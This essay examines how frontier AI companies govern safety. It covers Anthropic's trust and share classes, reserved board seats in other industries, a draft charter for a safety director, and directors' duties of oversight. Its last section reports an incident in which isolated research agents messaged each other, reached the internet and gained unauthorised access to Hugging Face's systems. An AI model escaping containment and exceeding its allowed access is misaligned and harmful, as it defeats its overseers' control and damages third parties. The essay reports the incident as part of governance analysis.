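The Class F share lasts until the company that holds it has had fewer than three of the seven co-founders as members for 90 days. Until then, a majority of the remaining co-founders decides how to vote it. If they cannot reach a majority, its votes are split the same way as the Class A votes.

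| Co-founders remaining | Number who can decide the Class F vote |
| --- | --- |
| Seven or six | Four |
| Five or four | Three |
| Three | Two |
| Two or fewer, for 90 days | None, because the share ends |

As co-founders leave, control becomes concentrated in fewer hands before it disappears. If only Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and one other co-founder remained, the siblings could together decide the 50.1% vote. If four remained and split evenly, Class A holders would decide. A co-founder's departure can therefore affect the outcome more than any number of share sales.

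Suppose one of the three remaining co-founders leaves on 1 March 2031. With only two left, the Class F share ends 90 days later, on 30 May. From then on, Class A holders elect three directors, and the trust still elects the other four because the Class T share has no expiry date.

At that point the board divides into three groups of similar size, and directors start serving three-year terms. If each group has one of the three ordinary seats, Class A holders can replace one of those directors a year. An investor who buys a large stake will need to win elections at three successive annual meetings to replace all three, and will still be outvoted 4–3 if the trust has kept its seats full.

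Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have gone. That is largely right about the board, but trustees would still have no authority over daily management. An override that requires the Class F vote would also become impossible unless the rules provide a substitute, so the trust would become harder to restrain just as its designers were leaving. It therefore needs to recruit good trustees while the founders are still there, even though the founders' presence makes the trust look less important.

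### The criticisms and Anthropic's replies

Outsiders have had trouble checking any of this. As of early October 2026, Anthropic had not published the trust agreement or a separate voting agreement that the trust seemed to be party to. loops pointed out that the voting agreement might require the trust to elect directors in a particular way, though there was no evidence that it did. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, also said the trust lacked transparency.

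Anthropic and its lawyers published summaries in 2023 that disclosed more than most private companies reveal, including several unflattering details such as the failsafe and the duty to consult the chief executive. But a summary is not enough to settle a dispute over a percentage or a definition, and the people who wrote these summaries had designed the trust. loops thought that Anthropic might publish the agreements as part of the listing. The place to look for them is among the exhibits to the registration statement, which Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) updated on 17 November.

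Critics of the failsafe object that a body meant to resist stockholders should not need their permission to exist. Anthropic replied in 2023 that it is "rare to get something like this right on the first try", so there had to be some way to repair a trust that went wrong. That was a good reason to have an override at the beginning, but it is weaker now that the trust has its full powers and the company is among the most valuable in the world. The same stockholder vote could remove a trust for being corrupt or incompetent, or merely for disagreeing with the founders. An override limited to misconduct, with an outside judge, would allow removal for corruption or incompetence but not for disagreement.

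Anthropic pointed to the phase-in when answering complaints that the trust had gained influence too slowly. The phase-in explains why the trust did not have more rights in 2023, but not why the trustees left seats empty after gaining the right to fill them. They may have been looking for unusually good candidates. Hastings and Narasimhan are busy people who have run large companies, and Anthropic took a year to choose the first trustees. The trust could still have elected an interim director while it searched. Even a six-month appointment would have preserved the majority, and the director could have stepped aside when the trustees found somebody better.

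The last main criticism is about expertise. According to the registration statement, the trust is meant to have trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. No trustee has been a technical AI safety researcher since Christiano left in April 2024. (He later joined OpenAI's safety committee.) When Anthropic announced Bernanke's appointment, it listed the trustees' combined experience as global health, national security, law, policy and economics, and did not include AI safety in that list.

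Anthropic replies that the effects of advanced AI extend well beyond technology. When Cuéllar joined, the company said the trust's membership reflected AI's implications for health, security and society as a whole. Bernanke can help the trust think about unemployment and financial crises, and Fontaine about war. Stubbs has led large scientific projects and should be able to read a technical report critically, though his field is cosmology. Cuéllar had helped to lead a California working group on frontier models, so the trust lost some of its relevant knowledge when he left.

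Broad experience is useful to the trustees, whose main job is choosing directors, because they need to recognise good judgment and resist flattery. The lack of AI safety researchers among them would matter less if the directors they chose were specialists, but none of the four Class T directors has been an AI safety researcher either. Trustees who don't know the field will probably find it hard to tell which of two safety experts would make the better director. They could fill the one empty place among the trustees with a specialist and ask that person to lead the search for another specialist to take Kreps's seat on the board.

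### A foundation that replaced a board

Anthropic's trust is unusual in the United States, but foundations in northern Europe have controlled large companies for generations. The best-known example is the Novo Nordisk Foundation, which controls Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of the diabetes and weight-loss drugs Ozempic and Wegovy. The foundation owns about 28% of the shares through a holding company, and some of those shares carry extra votes, which give it about 77% of the vote.

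In 2025 Novo Nordisk was losing ground to its American rival Eli Lilly, and its share price had fallen by more than half since mid-2024. The company announced in May that its chief executive would leave. The board then wanted to add a few members with new skills and keep some continuity, while the foundation wanted a much larger change in the board's membership, and soon.

On 21 October the company announced that seven of its eight shareholder-elected directors would leave, including the chair, Helge Lund. The four employee-elected directors stayed. The foundation nominated its own chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, a former chief executive of Novo Nordisk, to lead the new board. Shareholders elected him and other new directors on 14 November.

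Anthropic's trust went far longer without filling Kreps's seat, partly because it had less motive to act. The foundation's endowment rises and falls with Novo Nordisk's shares, and it could see the price dropping every day. Anthropic's trustees have no such stake, by design, so they have no financial reason to hurry when a seat is empty. That gives them one less reason to favour a risky release, but also one less reason to pay attention. A deadline for filling seats could supply some of the missing pressure.

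Novo Nordisk also shows how much power a controlling body can have, since no stockholder vote could have stopped the foundation. Anthropic's trust has similar power over its four Class T seats and could in principle replace all four directors at once, but it cannot replace the other three, and it may then face an override. When seven directors left Novo Nordisk together, they took with them what they knew about the company's plans and problems. A board that oversees AI safety could lose its knowledge of past warnings in the same way.

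### What research on foundation ownership suggests

In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), the Copenhagen Business School economist Steen Thomsen and his colleagues Thomas Poulsen, Christa Børsting and Johan Kuhn compared Danish companies owned by foundations with companies under other kinds of ownership. The foundations kept their stakes for longer. Their companies borrowed less, replaced managers less often and were more likely to survive.

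This lends some support to Anthropic's claim that a patient controlling body can protect long-term aims. The comparison cannot prove that foundations caused the difference, because founders who give a company to a foundation may already have built a cautious, durable one. Lower turnover among managers could also mean either that foundations give good managers time or that they are slow to dismiss bad ones.

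In *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013), Henry Hansmann of Yale Law School and Thomsen used data from 2003 to 2008 on 113 foundation-owned Danish companies. They measured managerial distance, their term for how clearly a foundation's leadership was separated from that of the company it owned. Companies with more distance performed better financially. Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that distance helps a foundation's board judge the company as an owner would, instead of becoming absorbed in running it.

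Anthropic's trust is only partly separate from the company. No trustee sits on the company's board, and trustees own no stock. But the chief executive comments on prospective trustees, trustees advise the company's leaders on important decisions, and one trustee went directly from the trust to a senior job at the company. Bernanke is also due to contribute to Anthropic's economic research. Such contact gives trustees information they need, but a trustee who spends much of the year helping executives may find it harder to vote against them. Novo Nordisk and its foundation also became closer in 2025, when the foundation's chair became the company's chair too.

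The Danish results concern profit, debt and survival, and a company can do well on all three while selling a product that endangers other people. The foundations also own valuable shares, so they have a much stronger financial interest in the company than the trust does. And a public agency, the Danish Business Authority, supervises them and can remove board members who fail in their duties. Anthropic's lawyers, by contrast, gave the right to enforce the trust only to the company and its larger stockholders, the two groups whose interests the trustees are supposed to balance against everyone else's.

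## Writing a reserved safety seat

Anthropic's trust has no known deadline for filling an empty seat on the company's board, and California's memorandum with OpenAI sets no qualifications for the next chair of the safety committee. Lawmakers and contract lawyers in other industries have been writing such deadlines and qualifications for decades.

### Seats that law or contract already reserves

| Seat | Who qualifies | Who appoints | If the seat is empty |
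| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk expert on a large US bank's risk committee | Someone who has managed risk at a large, complex financial firm | The bank's board | The rule sets no deadline |
| Financial expert on a listed US company's audit committee | Someone who has prepared, audited or analysed comparable accounts, or supervised people who did | The company's board | The company must disclose that it has no expert and explain why |
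| Employee seats on a German supervisory board | Employees and, at larger companies, union representatives | The employees, by election | A court can appoint a temporary member |
| Outside director at a foreign-owned US defence contractor | A US citizen living in the country, eligible for a security clearance, with no earlier tie to the company or its owner | The owner, with the government's approval | The owner has 90 days, or must tell the government about the delay |

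The bank rule is the shortest. The Code of Federal Regulations (2017) requires one member of a bank's risk committee to have experience in "identifying, assessing, and managing risk exposures" at such firms. The chair cannot have worked for the bank in the previous three years. The Code of Federal Regulations (2023) requires the committee to meet and to review reports from the bank's chief risk officer at least quarterly. Banks must have a risk committee once they have $50 billion in assets, according to Chambers' *Banking Regulation 2025* (2025). But each bank's board decides who counts as an expert, and Bank Director's *What's a Risk Expert?* points out that "risk expert" is a much less clear term than "financial expert".

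German law has the most detailed rules for filling vacancies. Employees elect a third of the supervisory board at companies with more than 500 staff and half at companies with more than 2,000. At the larger companies, the chair breaks ties, and shareholders can choose the chair. If a board has been short of members for three months, a court can fill the vacancy on request. The court can act sooner at companies where employees hold half the seats, because any vacancy there counts as urgent. The court's appointee must meet any special qualifications for the seat and serves until the regular replacement arrives. Voters can also elect a substitute when they elect a member, and the substitute takes over automatically if that member leaves early.

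Defence contractors are the closest parallel to AI companies, because the owner mainly wants a profitable business while the government wants to keep secrets safe. Law Insider's *Special Security Agreement* (2007) reproduces a contract between the US Department of Defense, a Maryland contractor called SFA and SFA's owners in Luxembourg and Hungary. The contract required at least three outside directors, and the board had no quorum unless one of them attended. The owner could remove an outside director, but the removal took effect only after the government had raised no objection and approved a successor. The contract allowed immediate removal only to prevent a legal violation or damage to the company.

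A stricter arrangement takes the owner's votes away altogether and gives them to cleared US citizens called proxy holders, who also become directors. DCSA's *Proxy Agreement*, a template from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), sets out how they replace one another:

1. The remaining proxy holders nominate a successor. The owner may not suggest anyone.
2. The owner has 20 days to veto the nominee and need not give a reason. Silence counts as acceptance.
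3. If the owner vetoes three nominees in a row, the third takes the seat anyway once DCSA approves, unless the owner appeals to DCSA with reasonable cause.
4. DCSA briefs the new proxy holder on the job.

A resignation that would leave only one proxy holder doesn't take effect until a successor accepts. The owner can therefore refuse candidates, but can't keep a seat empty by refusing all of them.

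Federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, also require these contractors to have a permanent security committee on the board. Management selects the company's security officer, but the committee's chair must agree to the choice and to any replacement. This requirement prevents executives from quietly replacing the officer, who is the committee's principal adviser and the person the directors depend on for information.

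### What these seats have achieved

Economists Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining studied Germany's employee board seats in *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021). Until August 1994, German stock corporations of almost any size had to give employees a third of the supervisory board. A reform then exempted new companies with fewer than 500 staff but kept the rule for existing ones. The economists compared companies founded shortly before the reform with those founded shortly after, and used another type of company, which the reform didn't affect, to check for other differences between the two periods.

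The study found no effect on wages or on the share of company income that went to workers. If anything, companies with employee directors invested more. This is good evidence that reserving a minority of seats doesn't have to deter investors. But employees had a third of the votes and a clear interest in higher pay, and they still didn't get it. A safety director with one vote in nine should expect to lose votes too, unless the seat comes with some power beyond its vote. The study could not measure whether employee directors prevented rare disasters, which is the main purpose of a safety seat.

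The evidence on bank risk committees differs depending on whether banks chose to have them. Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli (2013) scored US banks on the strength of their risk management from 1995 to 2010. The score included the chief risk officer's status and pay, whether the board's risk committee had an independent director with financial experience, and how often that committee met. Banks with higher scores before the 2008 crisis had fewer bad loans during it and a lower risk of extreme losses.

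But banks that were already careful may have been more likely to build strong risk departments. Lakshmi Balasubramanyan, Naveen Daniel, Joseph Haubrich and Lalitha Naveen avoided this problem by studying banks that the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 forced to change. The law required banks with more than $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee, and those with more than $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. The researchers compared banks that had to change with banks that already complied, and banks just above each threshold with banks just below it. Neither the committee nor the officer had a detectable effect on risk. Apparently, a bank can meet the requirement without becoming more careful.

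Mark DeFond, Rebecca Hann and Xuesong Hu (2005) examined how share prices reacted when US companies put 702 new outside directors on their audit committees. Prices rose when the new director had accounting experience, but not when the director was a financial expert only in a looser sense, such as a former chief executive. The rise was concentrated in companies that were already well governed. If investors were right, an expert needs direct experience of the work and colleagues who will listen.

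We know of no comparable study of outside directors at defence contractors, and one might be hard to do because the failures are often secret.

**AI companies can copy the terms of these seats more easily than the enforcement behind them.** Bank supervisors can inspect a bank and order changes. DCSA can end a contractor's access to classified work, which may be most of its business. A frontier AI company needs no comparable licence to release a model in the United States, so its charter has to give someone else a reason and a right to act when a seat stays empty. Accountants have exams, professional standards and published accounts to work from, whereas AI safety has no agreed qualification and a company's most informative test results are often confidential.

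### Proposals for AI companies

The newest detailed study, *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026), is mainly a warning about directors who choose their own successors and can override investors for the sake of a mission. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an eleven-member board with nine independent directors. Those directors were responsible for Ben & Jerry's social mission and brand, while Unilever controlled its finances and operations.

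For two decades the two sides settled their disputes in private. According to the directors, Unilever dropped a plan to close a Vermont factory in 2008 after they objected. But the directors also opposed sales in Israeli-controlled territories beyond the country's 1967 borders, and in July 2021 the company announced, at their insistence, that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. The decision cost investors money, and Unilever faced boycotts, lawsuits and divestment by several US states. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee everything needed to keep selling in those territories permanently, which was the opposite of what the directors wanted.

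Fried and Reiter think OpenAI's directors failed in the same way in 2023. They expect few companies to choose such boards unless investors can remove the directors, as a supermajority of stockholders can remove Anthropic's trust. They also doubt that one or two companies with such boards would help society much, since competitors could take the opportunities those companies gave up. Their argument rests on three companies, and Fried was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes. They also argue that the directors in the dispute over Israel exceeded their mandate. The governing documents listed eleven social priorities, such as sustainability and philanthropy, and called the mission nonpartisan. The directors said they were acting under that mission, so even a written list did not prevent a dispute over what they could decide.

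In *AI Governance*, the investment firm Variant starts from the opposite worry, that a mission body will have too little power. It argues that a right to be consulted before a release is nearly worthless because the company can listen and go ahead anyway. It wants the body to have a right to block specific actions, such as the release of a model that has crossed a defined risk threshold, worded so that a court could tell whether the company had complied. This would also reduce the danger that Fried and Reiter describe, because a director who can block only listed actions has less room to pursue other causes.

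*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic protected their boards against the wrong people, because the greater threat came from employees and suppliers who also owned shares ("superstakeholders"). Its main remedy is to tie their pay to safety. An employee would receive shares after about three years, more if the company had met its safety goals and fewer if it had caused accidents. An outside body like Anthropic's trust would judge the results, because a board that had lost interest in safety could manipulate them. The chapter concedes that some dangers would appear only long after the shares had been paid out.

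This proposal would complement a safety seat, because a director who can delay a release is in a stronger position if the staff waiting for it also lose money when the release goes wrong.

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) considers a separate body that could advise directors, review releases, commission outside audits or receive whistleblower reports. The paper recognises that such a body usually can't force the directors to do anything. Two failures illustrate the problem. Google closed its external AI council a week after announcing it, amid protests over some of its members. At Axon, which makes Tasers, nine of the eleven members of the ethics board resigned in 2022 after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them first.

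Schuett and colleagues' most useful point for a safety director is that directors work part-time and depend on management for information, so they need an independent ally inside the company. Jonas Schuett argued separately in 2023 that frontier developers should have an internal audit team for this purpose. Internal auditors check whether a company's controls work in practice and report to the board instead of the executives whose work they check.

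### What AI laws require of boards

None of the three main US state laws on frontier AI is known to require a safety director, set qualifications for one or give a company a deadline for replacing one.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest. A large developer must publish a safety framework that includes its internal governance practices, but the company decides what those practices are. The law also requires an anonymous channel for employees to report dangers. At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. A new safety director in California has a legal basis for seeing employees' warnings from her first quarter, whatever her predecessor arranged.

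New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and requires developers to publish frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours ("New York RAISE Act", The Paypers, November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028 ("Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI", Morrison Foerster, July 2026). If a safety director receives the full audit report, it could give her evidence unfiltered by executives.

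The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies sign voluntarily, goes a little further. Signatories agree to assign oversight of the most serious risks, for example to a committee of the board. The code doesn't specify who should sit on such a committee or how to replace its members.

A safety framework can also leave out governance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one company's policy zero for oversight bodies outside the board because the policy mentioned none. Anyone who wants a reserved safety seat will have to write it into the company's own documents.

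### A draft, term by term

This draft is for a Delaware company with nine directors. The charter creates a single Class S share, which carries the right to elect one director but has no claim on profits. A lawyer would need to tighten the wording, but the design choices would be the same.

#### Role

> The safety director chairs the safety committee. She may suspend the release of a new model, or a test that company policy classes as high-risk, once for up to 30 days. The board may end the suspension early only if two-thirds of all directors in office vote to do so and record their reasons.

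The main choice is between a delay and a veto. Delaware law lets a charter give one director more voting power than the others, so a company could make the veto permanent. That would protect the public better against a reckless board, but it would make one person responsible for every release and give everyone else a strong reason to control who holds the seat. A delay gives her time to persuade two or three colleagues, but a determined majority can wait 30 days and then release the model.

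#### Qualifications

> She has spent at least three of the past seven years testing advanced AI systems for dangerous behaviour, building safeguards for them or reviewing such work. She has not worked for the company in the past three years. Nobody in her household owns shares in the company or a competitor. If any tie to either arises, she tells the appointing panel within five days, and the panel decides within 14 days whether she must recuse herself or resign.

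The first sentence describes work she has done, because research on audit committees suggests that a loose definition of expertise adds little. The three-year gap comes from the bank rule. Defence contractors have a much stricter test. The Defense Security Service's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding FOCI* (foreign ownership, control or influence) rules out any earlier contract, investment or job with the company or its owner, for both the nominee and her immediate family. In AI that would exclude too many of the people who understand the systems. Under that test, Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021, could never have joined its safety committee. The drawback of the looser test is that a former employee may still have friends at the company and be reluctant to embarrass them.

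#### Appointer

> A panel of three people holds the Class S share. A science academy, an engineering society and a consumer organisation each name one member. The board may reject the panel's first and second candidates but not its third. The company pays the safety director a fixed fee, which it may not change during her term.

The limited veto and the fixed fee both come from the proxy agreement. The fee stops executives from rewarding or punishing the safety director through her pay. An outside panel keeps the chief executive from choosing the director, but it may misjudge what the company needs. The board's independent directors would know the business better, but if they chose her, the seat would lose its independence whenever they lost theirs.

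#### Length of term and removal

> She serves for four years and may serve one further term. Only the panel may remove her without cause. If two-thirds of the other directors ask the panel to do so, it must answer them in writing within 30 days.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* doubts that people who serve one-year terms, as Anthropic's trustees do, will come to identify with the organisation they oversee. A four-year term gives a safety director time to learn how the company works and to remain on the board after an unpopular decision. Outside directors at defence contractors usually serve five years, according to the Defense Security Service's *Partnering With Outside Directors & Proxy Holders To Strengthen FOCI Boards* (2018).

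The drawback is that colleagues may be stuck with a bad director. *Navigating Foreign Ownership Mitigation in the Commercial Space Era* (Brower and Capito, 2025) describes this problem at contractors, where an outside director facing removal may complain to the government that the owner is trying to exert improper control. The panel needs to be willing to hear the company's side.

#### Deadline and alternate

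> The panel keeps an approved alternate, briefed twice a year, and elects that person within seven days of a vacancy. If the alternate is unavailable, the panel has 60 days to elect someone else. If the panel misses that deadline, the science academy's president has 14 days to choose someone, whom the panel must elect. While the seat is empty, the company may not release a model more capable than its existing ones unless every member of the safety committee agrees.

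The alternate resembles the German substitute but needs a vote of the Class S share to join the board, because Delaware directors cannot have stand-ins. The restriction on releases gives the company a reason to want the seat filled, but the company cannot fill it. If the panel is slow, the company may have to hold back a product for up to 74 days through no fault of its own. A shorter deadline would reduce that delay but lead to more hurried appointments.

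#### Information

> The safety director receives the full results of every safety test at the same time as the chief executive. Regular reports go to an address that belongs to the seat and passes to the next holder. The company may not appoint or dismiss its head of safety testing without the safety director's written agreement.

In the earlier example, the engineer's successor would have received the Friday emails if they had been sent to an address that belonged to the seat. The last sentence adapts the contractors' rule on security officers. It protects the person most likely to bring bad news, but it also gives a part-time director a say in managing staff. If she protects the head of testing, that person may become hard to replace, even for poor work.

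#### Amendment

> Any change to these terms, whether by amendment, merger, consolidation or otherwise, requires the panel's written consent. The company may not sell its models, or license them exclusively, to anyone who has not adopted the same terms. Every five years the panel and the board review the terms together and publish the result.

Strong protection against amendment also makes mistakes hard to correct. Anthropic's stockholder override reduces that risk but makes its trust easier to overrule. The five-year review is a weaker safeguard because the panel can refuse every change the board proposes.

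### Three tests of the draft

Suppose the safety director resigns without warning on 3 May 2027, and the company plans to release a new model on 20 May. The panel has until 10 May to elect the alternate, who then has ten days to read the test results in the seat's mailbox. If the results worry him, he can suspend the release until mid-June.

If the alternate took a job at a rival in April and nobody replaced him on the list, the seat could stay empty until 2 July, or 16 July if the academy's president has to choose. The company can still release on 20 May, but only if every remaining committee member agrees. If they are all generalists, they may agree because none of them can see what is wrong. In this case, the draft slows the release without supplying the missing expertise.

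Suppose the director stays, but her husband becomes head of sales at a competitor and receives shares that he can't sell for four years. She tells the panel, which asks her to resign because recusal would leave her with almost nothing to do. The company loses a good director through no fault of hers. If the chief executive had instead complained about a small consulting job she did years ago, the panel could have let her stay.

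The hardest test is a change of owner, such as when a cloud computing company offers to buy the AI company in a merger that would cancel the Class S share. In *Warner Communications v. Chris-Craft* (1989), the Delaware Court of Chancery held that stockholders with a right to vote on charter amendments that harmed their class could not use it to block a merger with the same effect. In *Elliott Associates v. Avatex* (1998), the Delaware Supreme Court held that stockholders could vote on such a merger because their charter had added the words "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise". With those words in the draft, the buyer needs the panel's consent.

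A buyer could agree to keep the seat, then move development of the next model to a different subsidiary. Defence contracts only partly address this. SFA's agreement covered present and future subsidiaries, but it stopped applying to any subsidiary that SFA sold. The draft's ban on selling or exclusively licensing models goes further, because the new subsidiary would have to adopt the same terms before receiving any models.

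The buyer could also hire the company's researchers instead of buying the company. Microsoft did something similar in 2024, when it recruited most of Inflection AI's staff and paid for a licence to the startup's models. No charter can prevent people from changing jobs, so the safety director could keep full powers over a company that no longer develops AI.

Ben & Jerry's directors kept their contractual rights through the sale to Unilever and for 25 years afterwards. In 2025 Unilever moved its ice-cream brands into a separate company, and that December Ben & Jerry's introduced new term limits and removed the board's chair, according to Reuters reports that Fried and Reiter cite. A charter that fixes the length of the safety director's term makes it harder for a new owner to do this.

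### Objections to a reserved seat

A reserved seat may isolate safety, because the other eight directors can leave the subject to the one who holds the seat and outvote her when she raises it. Under US securities rules, naming a financial expert does not reduce the other directors' duties, and a charter can include the same provision for safety. Having more than one such director also helps. Contractors normally need three outside directors, and the Defense Security Service planned to judge nominees by what they would add to the whole board, because a group made up only of security experts might ruin the business, while executives alone might fail to protect the secrets. An AI company could create two safety seats on the terms above and stagger them by two years, so that an experienced director normally remains when the other leaves and one can still vote if the other has to recuse herself.

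Specialists are also scarce. The defence agency kept no list of candidates, so companies had to find their own, and some people hold several seats. The American Conference Institute's conference programme *Polling & Hypothetical Scenarios* lists one speaker as an outside director at four companies. In 2018 the agency said it expected to reject nominees who already sat on more than three other boards. AI companies would be less able to share directors, since nobody should oversee two competitors. But filling two seats at each of five developers, with an alternate for every seat, would take only 20 people. Universities, government testing offices and independent evaluators could probably supply them if the pay made up for the shares and consulting work these people would have to give up.

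The objection about capture is harder to answer. Members of an outside panel may come to share the company's views after years of friendly meetings, or they may all come from one intellectual circle. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* describes Anthropic's first trustees as largely aligned with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. One group would find it harder to take over the panel if three unrelated institutions named its members, though each institution could still accept donations from AI companies. The panel should publish those donations along with its reasons for each appointment.

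A government agency could approve the candidates instead, as DCSA does for contractors, and a company would find it harder to influence the agency through gifts. But governments also buy AI for their armies and intelligence services, and an agency that wanted a model quickly might prefer a safety director who rarely used her power to delay one. Approval also gives an agency leverage over directors after their appointment. The 2018 paper warned that the agency could withdraw its approval from a director who was not fulfilling the role, though only after notice and a chance to respond. It is probably safer for an AI company to let the government comment on candidates and leave the decision to the panel.

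## Checking whether oversight still works

A company can fill a safety seat on time with a qualified person and still go a year or more without effective oversight. The new director first has to learn how the company tests its models, which past warnings turned out to matter, and who will answer her questions candidly.

### What a new director needs

A new director's first briefing should cover models in development as well as those ready for release, and someone other than the executive who wants the next launch should give part of it. She also needs to speak to the people who run the safety tests without their managers present, because a tester who thinks the official summary is too optimistic will rarely interrupt a meeting to say so.

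A standing rule that the company must report incidents to directors works better than a right for directors to ask about them. For example, the rule could require the company to tell a director within two days whenever a model gets past its restrictions, even during testing and even if no harm follows. Executives then don't decide whether the incident is worth a director's time, and the director doesn't have to suspect an incident to find out about it.

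A director who oversees safety will sometimes need advice from outside the company. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on an expert whom the company chose with reasonable care, so relying on that advice carries little legal risk. But her committee needs its own budget, because otherwise she will have to ask the executives to pay for a second opinion on their own work.

Time may be the scarcest resource for oversight. Directors of listed US companies typically report spending roughly 250 hours a year on each board. If the five members of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) did the same, they would have 1,250 hours a year between them for all their board duties, well short of the roughly 2,000 that one full-time employee works.

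### How long directors take to learn

Sterling Huang and Gilles Hilary (2018) found in *Zombie Board* that companies' value and profits rose with their directors' average tenure up to a point and then fell. The quality of acquisitions, financial reporting and pay decisions followed the same pattern. They think directors learn on the job for years, until closeness to management outweighs what they have learned. Successful companies might keep their directors longer, so Huang and Hilary also studied sudden deaths of outside directors. Share prices tended to rise when a death moved the board's average tenure towards the best level and to fall when it moved tenure away from that level.

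An early version of the paper found that financial results peaked at a board tenure of about nine years. The ten outside directors of the OpenAI Foundation have served about two and a half years on average, and Anthropic's three current Class T directors about one year. On this evidence, both groups still have a lot to learn. But the study did not measure safety, and the best tenure may be shorter in AI, where knowledge goes out of date faster.

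Na Li and Aida Sijamic Wahid's *Director Tenure Diversity and Board Monitoring Effectiveness* (2018) examines the mix of directors' tenures instead of the average. Boards with both long-serving and newer directors responded more strongly to poor results when deciding whether to replace a chief executive, and companies with this mix on their audit committees were less likely to have to correct their accounts. This supports staggering the terms of two safety seats.

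How much an outside director can learn also depends on the business. *When Are Outside Directors Effective?* (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2010) studied companies that new US rules had pushed to add outside directors. Performance improved where outsiders could easily get information about the company and worsened where they could not. Frontier AI companies are presumably among the harder ones to learn about, because their most informative test results are confidential and few people can interpret them.

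A tough new director may even receive less information than a friendly one. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007), by Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira, uses a mathematical model to explain why. In the model, a chief executive who tells directors more gets better advice but also gives them more grounds to intervene, so he has more to lose by being open with a more independent board. The model concerns ordinary business decisions, but it gives a safety director good reason to want her information rights in writing before she first disagrees with the chief executive.

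### The reporting system that Delaware law requires

A Delaware board has a duty to set up a reporting system for central risks, whoever holds the seats. According to the complaint in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the board of the ice-cream maker Blue Bell had no food safety committee, no rule requiring managers to report to it on food safety and no schedule for discussing the subject. Managers had received reports of contamination, but the minutes contained no evidence that the directors had heard about them. Blue Bell argued that it followed food regulations and that inspectors visited its factories. The Delaware Supreme Court responded, in effect, that this was not a system for informing the board about a risk the court called "mission critical".

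Two years later, the Delaware Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing, after two crashes of its 737 MAX aircraft had killed 346 people. Stockholders alleged that no board committee was specifically responsible for aircraft safety, that the audit committee concentrated on financial risk, and that directors received safety information when managers chose to send it. The court let the stockholders' main claim proceed. Boeing's directors settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid, and the company agreed to add a director with safety experience and appoint an ombudsman for employees' concerns.

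Neither ruling came after a trial, and neither depended on who had recently joined or left the board. When a safety director resigns, her colleagues still have the duty to oversee safety, and her successor has it from the first day. If the oversight system consists only of friendly emails from the head of testing to one director, her departure would leave the other directors badly exposed.

The rulings give less protection against the dangers of AI than against contaminated food, because courts have applied the duty of oversight most readily where a company had safety laws to obey. In 2009 the Court of Chancery refused to extend the duty to Citigroup directors who had misjudged the risk of mortgage investments. California's SB 53 helps because it gives developers a specific AI safety law to follow.

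### ChatGPT in 2022 and two delayed models

Helen Toner said in a May 2024 interview on The TED AI Show that OpenAI's board was not told in advance about ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 and learned of it on Twitter. She also said that Sam Altman had repeatedly given directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so they could not tell how well those processes worked.

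Bret Taylor, the new chair, told the podcast he was disappointed that Toner kept returning to these issues, and pointed to WilmerHale's finding that the old board had not acted out of concern about product safety. He and Larry Summers then wrote in The Economist that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, built on a model that had been available for more than eight months. Altman said he disagreed significantly with Toner's recollection of events.

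In their reply, Taylor and Summers did not dispute Toner's claim that the board got no advance notice of ChatGPT's launch. They said the launch had not seemed important enough to require it. That may well be true, but ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million users about two months later. If executives notify the board only of launches they expect to matter, directors will not hear about launches whose importance executives underestimate.

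The best evidence about the later arrangement is Zico Kolter's testimony at the Musk trial in May 2026. Not For Private Gain quote the transcript, in which he said there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had also caused delays on many other occasions by asking for more information before its final review, and he reported no pushback.

This is much better than learning about a product from Twitter. The committee evidently knew about the models before their release and had enough information to ask for more. Its requests for data may matter more than the formal delays, because they suggest that members did not simply accept what executives gave them.

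Kolter doesn't say which models the committee delayed, for how long, or what OpenAI changed before releasing them. Executives may not have pushed back because they respect the committee, or because it asked only for delays that caused them little trouble. He was also describing his own committee's work, just as Toner was defending a board she had served on. Their accounts also concern different types of event, so they can't show how much of the improvement came from new directors and how much from giving a committee a formal role in the release process.

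### The July 2026 incident

OpenAI's most serious known safety failure since its restructuring happened during cybersecurity tests involving a research model that it never intended to release. AI agents that were supposed to stay isolated communicated with one another, reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to Hugging Face's systems.

OpenAI had missed several earlier signs. It acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that an internal team had seen some of this behaviour in late May and that weaknesses in how the company escalated warnings contributed to the incident. The table lists those events alongside what is public about the committee.

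| Date in 2026 | What happened | What is public about the SSC's role |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | An internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | Nothing known |
| 27 June | Responders linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test but advised that they did not need to stop it | Nothing known |
| 5–7 July | OpenAI investigated an outage that the agents had caused, then resumed testing | Nothing known |
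| 9–13 July | Agents broke into outside systems, including Hugging Face's | Nothing known |
| 16–20 July | Hugging Face disclosed an attack, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents | Nothing known |
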